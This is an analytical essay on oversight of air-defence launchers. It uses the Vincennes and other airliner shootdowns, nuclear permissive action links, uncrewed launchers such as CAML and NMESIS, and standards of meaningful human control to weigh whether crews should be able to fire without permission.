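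### How many mistakes a second check removes

An officer with plenty of time can still fail to catch a launcher crew's mistakes. Suppose that 500 civil aircraft pass within range and the crew misjudges 2 per cent of them as hostile. That is 10 errors, each of which could lead to an attack. If a command post has to approve every attack, the number of errors left is

R = n × e × (1 − c)

where n is the number of civil aircraft, e the crew's error rate, and c the share of errors that the post catches. A post with its own radar and civil flight data might catch 90 per cent, which leaves one error. A post that sees only what the launcher sends might catch 20 per cent, which leaves eight. All these figures are illustrative.

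Officers at the second post may still notice that the crew has misread its display or broken a rule. But if the launcher's data are wrong, they see the same wrong data, as they would have with the misaligned Tor in Tehran if they had no other radar picture. To get down to one error with this post, the crew would have to cut its error rate from 2 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Giving the post independent information is probably easier than cutting the crew's error rate to an eighth.

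Overload can undo much of this benefit. If the officer at the well-informed post has time to check only half the requests and approves the rest unseen, the post catches 45 per cent of the errors instead of 90, leaving an average of 5.5. Automation bias would further lower the share of errors caught.

The share of errors caught is also a poor measure by itself, because a post that refused every request would catch all 10 errors but let every enemy aircraft through. A fair test would count the enemy aircraft a post wrongly let through as well as the airliners it saved. If 50 enemy aircraft came within range and the post wrongly refused to attack 4 per cent of them, two would get past.

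### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes had much of what a good command post needs when it shot down Iran Air flight 655 in July 1988. It had a powerful radar, data links to other ships and a large team in its combat information centre. Its captain, Will Rogers, had the authority to fire. But the team mistook the airliner, which had just taken off from Bandar Abbas in Iran, for an attacking F-14.

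Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the ship's data recordings with what the crew remembered.

| Time (GMT) | Airliner's distance and height in the ship's data | Events on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km, 270 m | The radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
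| 06:50 | 63 km, 1,900 m | An operator reports a military transponder code, and others hear that it is an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 54 km, 2,100 m | The ship tells headquarters that it intends to fire at 37 km |
| 06:52 | 37 km, 3,000 m | Rogers decides to hold fire for the moment |
| 06:53 | 30 km, 3,400 m | A petty officer starts giving repeated updates on the aircraft |
| 06:54:05 | About 22 km, 3,800 m | Rogers turns the firing key |
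| 06:54:22 | 19 km, 3,900 m | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 15 km, 4,100 m | The first missile hits |

The aircraft was on radar for about seven minutes before Rogers decided to fire. He learned of it as a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before the decision, hence the usual figure of four minutes. For most of that time, he was concentrating on the battle with the Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and equipment across the combat information centre.

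The airliner was probably labelled an F-14 because the device that read transponder replies was aimed at the wrong place. An operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but the device didn't follow the selected aircraft automatically. For almost 90 seconds, it kept picking up signals from the area around Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. The investigators thought it had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system recorded only a civil code from the airliner, but the F-14 label remained. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the remark, and nobody else challenged the identification.

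The mistake about altitude came later. Fogarty's team found that the altitudes reaching Captain Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45. A petty officer then began calling out that the aircraft was descending. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time.

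Three other crew members believed that the aircraft was descending, but it is unclear whether they concluded this independently. If they had all heard it from the same petty officer, their agreement was not further evidence of a descent. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led the crew to fit new data to the attack they expected. The investigators also thought the petty officer might have mixed up range and altitude, since the range was falling.

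### Why accounts of the altitude differ

The Pentagon first said publicly that the airliner was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Vincennes reported after the attack that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet. Fogarty's team traced one crew member's memory of that number to a reading from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling towards the sea. The recordings are the better evidence, and they show the aircraft climbing, as the crew of USS Sides also remembered.

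*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the US Navy, blames the change of track number. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about the airliner's old number, 4474, instead of its new one, 4131. The answer was that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the US Navy jet that now had that number.

Fogarty's team concluded that tracks had not been mixed up on the data link. This rules out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up 4474. The timeline shows that one operator opened that track for five seconds at 06:52, when it belonged to an aircraft about 200 km away flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although its recorded speed was about 380. This evidence supports Cox's account but doesn't prove it, because the investigators could not recover what Rogers and the adviser had looked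 at on their consoles.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had determined the decision to fire, because the false reports began only 20 to 30 seconds beforehand. The aircraft was still heading for the ship and had not answered any warnings. Fogarty's team noted that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

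### Two outside checks that failed

At 06:51 the Vincennes told the regional task force's headquarters that it intended to fire at an aircraft it had identified as an Iranian F-14. The commander there agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. Fogarty's team found that headquarters had no time to verify the ship's report. Like a command post that sees only the launcher's data, headquarters relied on the ship's identification, which was wrong.

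USS Sides, about 33 km from the Vincennes, could have provided a better check because it had its own radar as well as the data link. The ship's captain, David Carlson, recalled in a U.S. Naval Institute article that he had judged the aircraft harmless because it was climbing, it was slow, it gave off no radar signals, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship in this way.

Cox writes that Carlson took the aircraft for an airliner, but by Carlson's own account he still thought it was an F-14, though a harmless one. Specialists on the Sides had recognised the civil transponder code, but Carlson, their captain, found out only after the missiles had hit. The judgement was also easier to make from the Sides because the aircraft was not heading towards that ship. Even so, Carlson had noticed that the aircraft was climbing, which the Vincennes' crew got wrong.

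Carlson was astonished to hear that Rogers meant to fire, but he did not send a warning. He reasoned that a cruiser with Aegis and an intelligence team aboard must have better information, and remembered thinking, "He must know something I don't know." The independent check had worked up to that point, but it could not correct the error because Carlson's assessment never left his ship. He later accepted some responsibility for not pressing for a second look.

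Crowe recommended that the Navy show on the large screens whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and that a senior air-warfare officer confirm important reports like these before the captain fires. Both changes would have helped the Vincennes' crew read their own data correctly. To use the Sides' assessment as well, the Navy would have needed a rule that other ships tracking a target report their assessments before a launch. Rogers announced that he intended to fire more than two minutes before turning the key, which was enough time for Carlson to say that the aircraft was climbing.

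## Should a launcher be unable to fire without permission?

A well-informed command post can prevent a mistaken attack only if the launcher's crew waits for an answer. The operator in Tehran had orders to wait but fired twice without an answer. Those orders were a procedural hold, so the crew could still fire. A physical lock would prevent the launcher from firing until permission arrived.

If a crew always obeys, a lock that stops the launcher from firing without permission has the same effect as a rule against doing so. In both cases, no missile leaves the launcher if the command post refuses or doesn't answer. The lock makes a difference only when a crew would break the rule. It helps if the crew would have fired at an airliner, but it does harm if a real attack is under way, the radio is dead, and the crew would have been right to fire.

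### Locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have faced this choice longest with nuclear weapons. They want the weapons always to work when ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never to work otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to damage the other, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his 2017 testimony to a US Senate committee. If more officers can launch, an enemy will find it harder to disarm the country with a first strike, but a confused or disobedient officer is more likely to use a weapon.

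Feaver distinguishes two ways of settling the dilemma, assertive and delegative control. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, explains the difference by what happens when orders stop coming. Under assertive control the force fails safe, so nobody can use the weapons without action from the centre. Under delegative control it fails deadly, meaning the people who hold the weapons can still use them. By this test the Kub was assertive, because its launchers had no radar of their own. The Buk is delegative, because a TELAR's crew can still fire after losing its command post.

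Permissive action links enforce the "never" part. They are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for US nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were partly in allied hands. The earliest links were little more than combination locks. Later ones shut the user out after a few wrong attempts. A thief allowed three attempts would have a three-in-a-million chance of guessing a six-digit code.

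The links don't help with the "always" part, since a weapon is useless if its code never arrives. They don't guarantee the "never" part either, because Narang notes that they only delay unauthorised use and that someone with enough time and skill might get around them. A lock's protection also depends on who has the codes. Feaver ranks the technology below the rules for using it, and those rules below the people who carry them out. He describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find ways around them, sometimes without their commanders' knowledge.

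The Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, may be an example. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became an expert on nuclear safety, said that Strategic Air Command feared the unlock codes would be unavailable in a war, so it set them all to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. That doesn't quite contradict Blair, whose claim was about how the locks were set.

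Narang argues that every nuclear state eventually gives its forces the ability to use their weapons, and that states differ mainly in when they do so. Britain does it in peacetime, since its missile submarines carry everything their crews need to launch. Pakistan would probably do it early in a crisis because it fears losing communications. China would probably do it very late, perhaps only after a nuclear attack.

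Timing matters just as much for air defence. If Iran had locked its launchers in peacetime but unlocked them when it went on full alert, the Tor near Tehran would have been unlocked hours before PS752 took off. To prevent that attack, the lock would have had to open for one target at a time. For example, the command post could send a code that worked for a single target and expired after a minute. The crew would first have to report the target's position, and an officer who plotted it might notice that the launcher was misaligned.

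### The case for a lock

The argument for a lock of this kind has five premises:

1. A launcher's crew working alone cannot reliably tell an airliner from a military aircraft.
2. People at the command post have information that would correct the mistake.
3. Crews under pressure sometimes fire without permission, whatever their orders.
4. A lock would stop them.
5. The attacks that a lock rightly prevents would do more harm than the attacks it wrongly prevents would do good.

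The evidence about the crew's instruments is strong for the Buk, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted it. It is less certain that the command post has better information. Iran's military had information about PS752, but nobody outside Iran knows whether it reached the command centre. The separatists who fired on MH17 had no known access to civil flight data, so a lock controlled by their headquarters might only have delayed the attack. A lock controlled from Russia would have stopped them only if the Russians had withheld the codes, which is unlikely if they had sent the launcher to be used.

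The shootdowns are limited evidence that crews fire without permission, because some of the crews had it. The attack on PS752 is the clearest case of a crew firing without permission. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado was allowed to fire in self-defence under its rules of engagement. The captain of the Vincennes had the authority to fire, and his headquarters agreed beforehand, so it would probably have released a lock if it had controlled one. A lock would have saved the 176 people on PS752, but it would have made little difference in the other two cases unless the people controlling it had better information.

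A lock might not have stopped even the Tor's operator, depending on how the command centre handled its codes. Staff at an overloaded centre would have been tempted to send every crew a general code at the start of the alert, which is the sort of workaround Feaver warns about. In April 2003, Patriot batteries could not fire while their launchers were on standby, but the order to make the launchers ready also released a missile. Opening a lock should therefore never be enough to cause a launch.

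Whether a lock prevents more harm than it causes depends on how many civil and enemy aircraft come within range. In the earlier example, there are 500 civil and 50 enemy aircraft, and the crew mistakes 2 per cent of the civil ones for enemies. Suppose also that the link is down a tenth of the time, that the crew may then fire without permission, and that it recognises every enemy. While the link is down, the crew attacks an average of one civil aircraft and five enemy aircraft. A lock would save the civil aircraft but let the five enemy aircraft through. With 500 enemy and 50 civil aircraft, a lock would let 50 enemy aircraft through and save only 0.1 civil aircraft on average.

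The argument for a launcher that cannot fire without permission is strongest in a limited conflict beneath open air routes, where the crew encounters many airliners and few enemies, and weakest in a large war with the airspace closed. Closing the airspace also removes most of the danger to airliners while leaving crews able to fire without permission.

### The cost of waiting for permission

The most serious objection is that an enemy can disarm a locked launcher by cutting its link. Link failures were random in the example above, but an enemy will jam communications when its aircraft are coming. If the link is down for 60 per cent of the enemy aircraft but still only 10 per cent of the airliners, the lock in the first example lets 30 enemy aircraft through instead of five. A code short enough to read out over a radio would help if only the data link had failed, but an enemy may jam the radio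 too.

Justin Bronk, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, writes that Russia jammed Ukrainian missile batteries in the first days of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The Ukrainians had to move their launchers and radars urgently to escape air and missile strikes. Jamming can affect radars as well as communication links, so it doesn't follow that launchers lost contact with their command posts. But a battery that is moving and under electronic attack is likely to have trouble keeping every link open.

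The Ukrainian batteries recovered. According to RUSI's *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence*, from early March Russian aircraft could enter Ukrainian-controlled airspace only at very low altitude, because Russia could not reliably suppress or destroy Ukraine's dispersed, mobile missile systems. A launcher can be far from its command post and still take orders by radio, so this success does not prove that launchers must be able to fight alone. There seems to be no public study of how often Ukrainian Buk crews have fired without a command post since 2022, or of how many mistakes they made when they did.

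A lock also makes the command post a more valuable target. In the earlier calculation, each radar had an even chance of surviving a raid, and an enemy had one chance in 64 of disabling all six TELARs. If the TELARs need codes from a single command post, and the post also has an even chance of surviving, the enemy's chance of disabling the battery rises to slightly more than one in two.

The battery could give codes to more holders, such as brigade headquarters and a neighbouring command post. With three independent holders, the chance of losing them all falls to one in eight. But this creates more opportunities for a mistaken approval. Suppose each holder would wrongly approve an attack on a particular airliner 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A crew that asks them in turn until one agrees gets approval 27 per cent of the time. A rule that one refusal binds everyone would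 prevent this, but the holders would need working links to tell one another about refusals.

Approval also takes time, and how much time a crew has depends mostly on the target's speed. The longest that a crew can wait for an answer and still hit the target is roughly

A = (R − d) / v − d / u − r

where R is the target's distance when the crew finds it, d the shortest distance at which the missile can hit it, v the target's speed, u the missile's speed, and r the launcher's reaction time. Take a launcher with the Buk's missile speed of 850 metres per second, minimum range of 3.5 km and reaction time of 18 seconds, and a target 34 km away that is flying straight towards it.

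| Target's speed | Time available for approval |
|---|---|
| 250 metres per second, like an airliner or a cruise missile | About 100 seconds |
| 700 metres per second, like a fast anti-radar missile | About 21 seconds |
| 1,500 metres per second, like a ballistic missile | None |

If the crew asks for permission while it prepares to fire, it gains up to 18 seconds. Earlier warning helps much more. A search radar that finds the slowest target at 120 km gives the command post over seven minutes. Feaver says the best reforms of nuclear command give people more time to decide, and the same is true here.

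### The Patriot approval rule

US commanders accepted these drawbacks in 2003. According to Hawley, after a Patriot destroyed the Navy F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation. He writes that the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", because there is often too little time to ask permission before attacking a ballistic missile. He reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

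This rule was a procedural hold. As far as Hawley's account shows, the crews could still have fired without permission. But because everybody was expected to obey the rule, waiting for approval could delay firing as much as it would with a lock. Supporters of procedural holds can therefore claim that a rule avoids the problem of slow approval only if it has exceptions or they expect crews to break it.

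The rule was never tested in that war. The Patriots launched no more missiles during the invasion, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley's judgement that the batteries were out of the fight is therefore based only on the time an engagement takes. *Meaning-less Human Control* repeats this judgement but takes it from Hawley, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The Tornado shootdown supports removing the self-defence exception, because the crew fired under it. If crews may fire without permission whenever they believe they are under attack, requiring permission at other times doesn't protect aircraft that they mistake for attackers. The same exception would have let the operator in Tehran fire at PS752 if he thought the supposed cruise missile was aimed at him.

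### Designs between a rule and a lock

A commander can allow a launcher's crew to fire without permission at some targets but not others, and engineers can build some of those limits into the equipment.

| Design | What it protects against | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limited to a sector | Attacks on known air routes | The launcher's direction reading is wrong |
| Permission limited by altitude | Attacks on airliners at cruising height | An airliner is climbing or landing |
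| Permission that expires | A crew acting on old orders | Commanders renew it without checking |
| Hold fire when contact is lost | A crew treating silence as consent | An enemy cuts the link |
| Independent feed of civil flights | Attacks on listed airliners | The data are missing, late or false |
| Two people needed to fire | One person panicking or disobeying | Both trust the same wrong display |

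A rule against firing above 5 km would have protected MH17, which was shot down at 10 km, but not Iran Air flight 655, which was below 4 km. PS752 was less than three minutes into its climb, so the rule probably would not have protected it either. The rule would also protect enemy bombers at high altitude.

A sector limit might have made no difference in Tehran, or even given false reassurance. If the crew had permission to fire only towards Iraq, the Tor's misalignment would have made PS752 appear to be in the permitted sector. A device that enforced the limit using the same direction reading would have made the same error.

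Setting permission to expire is useful when commanders grant it in response to a particular danger. If Iran had allowed crews to fire without asking for two hours after its missile attack at about 02:00, the permission would have ended more than two hours before PS752 took off. But Iran was still expecting retaliation, so its commanders would probably have renewed the permission.

Restricting a launcher that has lost contact to targets faster than 400 metres per second could be more selective, because airliners in service today fly well below that speed. Even with the Buk radar's possible error of almost 90 metres per second, an airliner flying at 250 would still register below the limit. The crew could defend itself against fast anti-radar missiles, if its equipment was capable of that, but not against slow cruise missiles. The limit would not have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, because the Patriot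 system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist.

A feed of civil flights addresses the lack of information directly. *Meaning-less Human Control* quotes Bronk's assessment that the Tor's crew lacked "a solid picture of the known traffic" in Iranian airspace. Even without a command post, a receiver on the launcher could pick up the signals airliners send to ground controllers. In Tehran, it would have shown PS752 to the southeast, where the Tor's display showed nothing. The Tor's display showed an aircraft at the same distance to the southwest, which would have been missing from the feed. Software could have recognised that pattern and warned of the misalignment.

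The feed should only be able to stop an attack. If crews assumed that any aircraft missing from the feed was an enemy, an airliner with a broken transponder would be in danger. An enemy could also transmit false civil signals to protect its own aircraft, so crews would need a way to override the feed, preferably with a second person's agreement.

Minuteman missile crews already work under a two-person rule. Two officers have to agree that a launch order is genuine and turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Another launch centre has to do the same. A TELAR's commander and an operator could each have a key. This would guard against a frightened commander more than against a mistaken identification, because both people would see data from the same radar.

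### Permission given in advance

Pre-delegation means giving subordinates permission in advance to act in specified circumstances. Feaver and Kenneth Geers examine its nuclear history in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. The title comes from instructions President Dwight Eisenhower approved in 1957, which let the armed forces use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time for a presidential decision. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders had some authority of this kind.

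The main advantage of permission given in advance is that an enemy can't remove it by cutting a link or killing the president. It is also much cheaper than communications that could survive every attack, and the president can make it as narrow as he or she likes. Feaver and Geers think the case is much stronger for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped air-defence missiles of the time. Those missiles had little time to hit an attacker, and a mistaken launch over North America was less likely to start a wider war than one against the Soviet Union.

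Only the argument about time applies to ordinary air defence. A mistaken launch by a TELAR can kill hundreds of people in an airliner, which is a serious error even by the standards of conventional war. Commanders would need to write the conditions narrowly, but narrow conditions may not fit an attack that nobody foresaw. Feaver and Geers also point out that permission is hard to take back in a fast-moving crisis, even after communications return.

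They add that pre-delegation can't work if a lock blocks the commander. A commander who may act without higher approval must have everything needed to give a valid order, including the codes, and could therefore also give an unauthorised order that looked valid to subordinates. But a lock can still restrain the commander's immediate subordinates. A brigade could give a Buk command post permission to act alone while the TELARs stayed locked until the post sent a code. The battery could then keep fighting after losing contact with the brigade, but a TELAR that lost contact with the post would still be unable to fire.

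### Launchers with no crew

All of these designs assume somebody is at the launcher. The US Army is developing a launcher with nobody aboard, the Common Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher (CAML). *Army developing new iterations of autonomous missile launcher* (Skelley, 2025) traces CAML to a 2020 project to drive and fire an artillery rocket launcher remotely. Army engineers turned that vehicle into an unmanned launcher without a cab. The heavier of two planned versions would fire Tomahawk cruise missiles or PAC-3 MSE interceptors, a newer version of the Patriot missile that hit the F/A-18 in 2003. The lighter one would carry artillery rockets or short-range air-defence missiles.

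CAML is still a prototype project, and the Army has not decided to put it into production. In August 2026 the Army chose the Georgia Tech Research Institute to integrate CAML's parts, under an agreement worth up to $33.4 million and expected to last about three years, according to the U.S. Army's *Army selects Georgia Tech Research Institute as Weapon Systems Integrator* (2026). The final launcher may sometimes carry a crew, since Shephard Media's *US Army's future autonomous launcher nears next phase* describes it as autonomous or optionally crewed.

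The Marine Corps is further ahead with NMESIS, which fires anti-ship missiles from a small truck with no one aboard. The driving is partly autonomous, as Marines can either steer the truck by remote control or have several trucks follow a lead vehicle. Calingo reported in *Corps views new ship-killing system as key to Force Design modernization* (2021) that, according to the programme's manager, the driving software is separate from the fire-control system and a Marine always plans the attack and fires the missile.

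The Corps plans to have 261 of these systems by 2033, according to *This unit will be the next to field the Corps' ship-killing missile* (Marine Corps Times, 2025). An upgrade due to start in 2026 would pass data digitally instead of having Marines relay it by hand. That would make attacks faster but remove a step where someone might notice an error. *U.S. Marine Corps Expands NMESIS Anti-Ship Missile Force* (Army Recognition, 2026) reports that the Corps ordered more of the trucks for $70.6 million in May 2026, with production running to September 2028.

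A lost link is easier to tolerate with NMESIS than in air defence. A ship travelling at 15 metres per second moves only 9 km in ten minutes, and the missile's range is more than 185 km, so the Marines may have time to restore contact before the target escapes. In the same time, an aircraft at 250 metres per second covers 150 km, and a ballistic missile may already have landed.

When a TELAR loses contact, its crew can look at the radar, try another radio and decide whether to fire. An uncrewed launcher has nobody aboard to do this. If the link fails before a person has chosen a target, either the launcher doesn't fire or its software selects the target. Engineers have to decide which before the launcher enters service. Patriot launchers already depend on operators in a separate control station.

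The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) restricted what semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms could do if they lost communications. These weapons attack only targets that a person has selected. After losing communications, they could still attack a target or specific group of targets that an authorised operator had already selected, but they were not to select and attack new targets by themselves. This directive applied until 2023, when the Department replaced it with a new version.

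The directive that contained the 2012 rule also allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or very large attacks, so the rule was not a general ban on machine decisions. Horowitz, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), says that officials and commentators often cite a nonexistent US requirement for a human in the loop. US policy therefore doesn't automatically rule out a launcher that selects its own targets after losing contact.

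An operator could select a group of targets in advance, for example by authorising an uncrewed launcher to attack any ballistic missile heading for a particular base. The launcher could then fire even if it lost its link to the operator. But software would still have to decide whether an object belonged to the group, and it could be wrong. In April 2003 the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that wasn't there. If the batteries had been out of contact with the tactical director and already had permission to fire at ballistic missiles, they could have attacked the false track without his order.

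## Does a TELAR working alone meet the standards for human control?

An operator who authorises a launcher to attack any ballistic missile chooses a category of targets, and software picks the individual ones. The crew of a TELAR working alone picks the individual target but may not know what it is. Whether people control these attacks depends on the standard used. Campaigners, governments and philosophers have proposed several, many under the name "meaningful human control". A lone crew meets the standards that only require a person to choose the target and fire, but usually fails those that also require the person to know enough about the target.

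### What the standards require

The British campaign group Article 36 made the phrase "meaningful human control" common in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. Under its standard, the people responsible need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and those who judge the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 (2024) still argued that states must not permit any weapon or practice that lacks meaningful human control. The group's main concern is weapons whose users don't choose, or even know, the specific target.

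The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also uses the phrase, for example in the headline of *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Its detailed proposals apply only to autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using them when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects, and proposes another on those that target people. Armed forces could use the rest only against "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. These remain military targets, unlike a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and may carry civilians in the afternoon.

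US policy uses different words in Directive 3000.09, which requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The international lawyer Aurel Sari still cited the January 2023 version in August 2026, in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) published the directive's text with commentary. The text covers everything from design to use, and it applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

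"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The US government has explained to other states that the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations. The standard can therefore apply to very different weapons, but it is hard to prove that any of them fails it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues for meaningful human control of AI in the Department.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for human control in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Operators must understand how the system works and chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. They must understand the situation around the target. They must also be able to question the computer's assessment. All three concern the operator's understanding and judgment, so requiring a person to press a button doesn't satisfy any of them.

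In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control that don't depend on anyone being near the trigger. The first, tracking, requires the people and machines together to respond to the relevant facts and moral reasons. For example, the fact that an aircraft is an airliner should stop an attack. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person who designed or used the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

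Another approach puts more weight on command than on control of each shot. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva negotiations, includes this approach, and its measures begin with "a responsible chain of command and control". Commanders can exercise command by deciding where a launcher goes, what it may attack and when it must stop. Judges in The Hague convicted three men over MH17 for decisions of this kind, made before the launch.

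### Four configurations compared

The table shows how four ways of operating a launcher compare with each standard. It assumes that the TELAR in automatic mode selects targets and fires unless its crew intervenes, though nobody outside the armed forces that use the Buk seems to have established whether it has such a mode. It also assumes that the crewless launcher's software selects targets after the link fails.

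| Standard | Launcher under a command post | TELAR alone, crew decides | TELAR alone, automatic mode | Crewless launcher without a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Met if the post has good information and uses it | Action yes, information usually no | Not met, since no person starts the individual attack | Not met |
| ICRC | Not an autonomous weapon, so ordinary law applies | The same | Acceptable only within strict limits | The same, but nobody can stop it in time |
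| Directive 3000.09 | Probably met | Probably met by the design, but its use may still be unlawful | Possible for defence against missiles | Doubtful |
| Bode and Watts | Possible | Fails on understanding the situation | Probably fails on all three conditions | Not met |
| Tracking | Good with civil flight data | Poor without outside data | Depends on the software and its data | The same |
| Tracing | Met by the post's crew and their commanders | Met if the crew or their commanders know its limits | Met if whoever switched it on knew its limits | Met only by designers and commanders |
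| Chain of command | Met | Depends on who sent it and with what orders | Depends on the limits set beforehand | The same |

These judgements apply to typical cases. A launcher under a command post can fail every demanding standard in the table if the post's computer selects the targets and a tired officer accepts its list. The launcher's crew would then have less influence over the choice of target than the crew of a lone TELAR with a good data feed from a distant radar station.

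A TELAR in automatic mode could do better on tracking than a human crew. If it received reliable data on civil flights and its software never fired at a listed aircraft, it would respond to the presence of an airliner better than a frightened crew without the data. A supporter of Article 36's standard would still object that nobody decided on the individual attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept the arrangement if somebody understood the software well enough to answer for it, but that would be hard to show for a complicated system.

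The crewless launcher is acceptable under all these standards if it holds fire when it loses its link, because then there is no attack to control. The difficulty arises if it goes on attacking without the link. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Automating Death* (2025) quotes a passage of the US directive under which a weapon should end an attack or seek more input from an operator if it cannot complete the attack in the time its commander intended. A launcher that ran out of time without a link would have to end the attack, because it could not seek input. But a launcher that completed its attack on time would comply with this passage even if its software had chosen the wrong aircraft.

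### A crew that decides freely but cannot identify its target

MH17 is the hardest case for these standards, because the crew apparently chose the target themselves but had no means of recognising an airliner.

On a narrow reading of human control, a person who selects a target and fires at it controls the attack. This reading is practical because investigators can usually find out whether a person had to launch the missile, but they have much more difficulty finding out what that person understood. Poor information is also an old problem in war. A howitzer crew fires at map coordinates without seeing the target, and nobody calls the howitzer autonomous. If every badly informed attack lacked human control, a treaty on autonomous weapons would also cover rifles fired at night.

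If the crew near Pervomaiskyi had no control over the attack, it might also seem unfair to hold them responsible for it. The narrow reading avoids this problem by treating the mistake as a failure to take precautions, which existing law already forbids.

On the wider reading, a decision made without adequate information isn't control, or at least isn't meaningful control. Its supporters argue from the purpose of human control, which is partly to make sure that force hits what people have good reason to attack. The crew apparently wanted to destroy a military aircraft and killed 298 civilians. They could choose which echo on the display the missile would hit, but they lacked the information to choose between a military aircraft and an airliner.

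The worry about blame doesn't defeat this view. A driver who speeds through thick fog controls the car but not whether anyone is standing in the road. The driver is still to blame for hitting a pedestrian, because the driver could have slowed down. Similarly, a crew can be responsible for firing without knowing what the target is, because they could have held fire. Philosophers have long treated freedom and knowledge as separate conditions of responsibility, and the disagreement is partly about whether "control" should include both.

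A better objection to the wider reading is that it needs a threshold. No crew has perfect information, and after a disaster it always looks as if they had too little. One way to make "adequate" more precise is to compare how a crew treats enemy aircraft with how it treats airliners:

O₂ = O₁ × h / a

Here O₁ is the ratio of enemy aircraft to airliners within range, and O₂ is the same ratio among the aircraft the crew attacks. The crew attacks a share h of the enemy aircraft and a share a of the airliners. In the earlier example, there are 5 enemy aircraft and 15 airliners. A crew that cannot tell them apart might attack 90 per cent of each. The ratio stays at one to three, so a quarter of its attacks hit enemies. With good flight data, the crew might still attack 90 per cent of the enemy aircraft but only 1 per cent of the airliners. The ratio rises to 30 to one, and 97 per cent of the attacks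 hit enemies.

When h and a are equal, the crew still decides on each launch, but drawing lots would protect the airliners just as well. This is the best argument for the wider reading. The formula only measures how well the decisions separate enemies from civilians. It doesn't set a minimum ratio, which depends on how dangerous the enemy aircraft are. It also doesn't show that a person is in control, since an unsupervised computer could score very well.

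A crew that knows it cannot identify aircraft can protect all the airliners by holding fire, though this lets the enemy through. It therefore controls how much risk it takes with other people's lives. A crew that takes the IFF's "foe" label literally lacks this control, because it will think it has identified an enemy. It also fails Bode and Watts's condition about understanding the system, as well as the one about understanding the situation.

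The wider reading is the better test of whether a launcher should be used near civil air routes. By that test, a lone TELAR lacks meaningful human control unless its crew gets a reliable identification from elsewhere or fires only at aircraft that clearly behave like attackers. It fails because of its sensors and data, and replacing the crew with a computer would not fix that. The narrow reading is more useful for deciding which weapons count as autonomous.

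A related problem arises if the crew receives an order by telephone to shoot at an aircraft coming from the west. The person giving the order may know about an expected air raid but have no radar picture, while the crew has the radar but doesn't know why the aircraft is there. Each may assume the other has checked the target. Tracing would lead to two responsible people, though neither had enough information to judge the target.

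### Verifying the target

The laws of war contain a more definite requirement than any of the general standards. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari notes that this is also customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

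Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military target, and identifying the particular object the weapon will strike. He developed this analysis for autonomous weapons, but it also helps explain what goes wrong in a crewed one.

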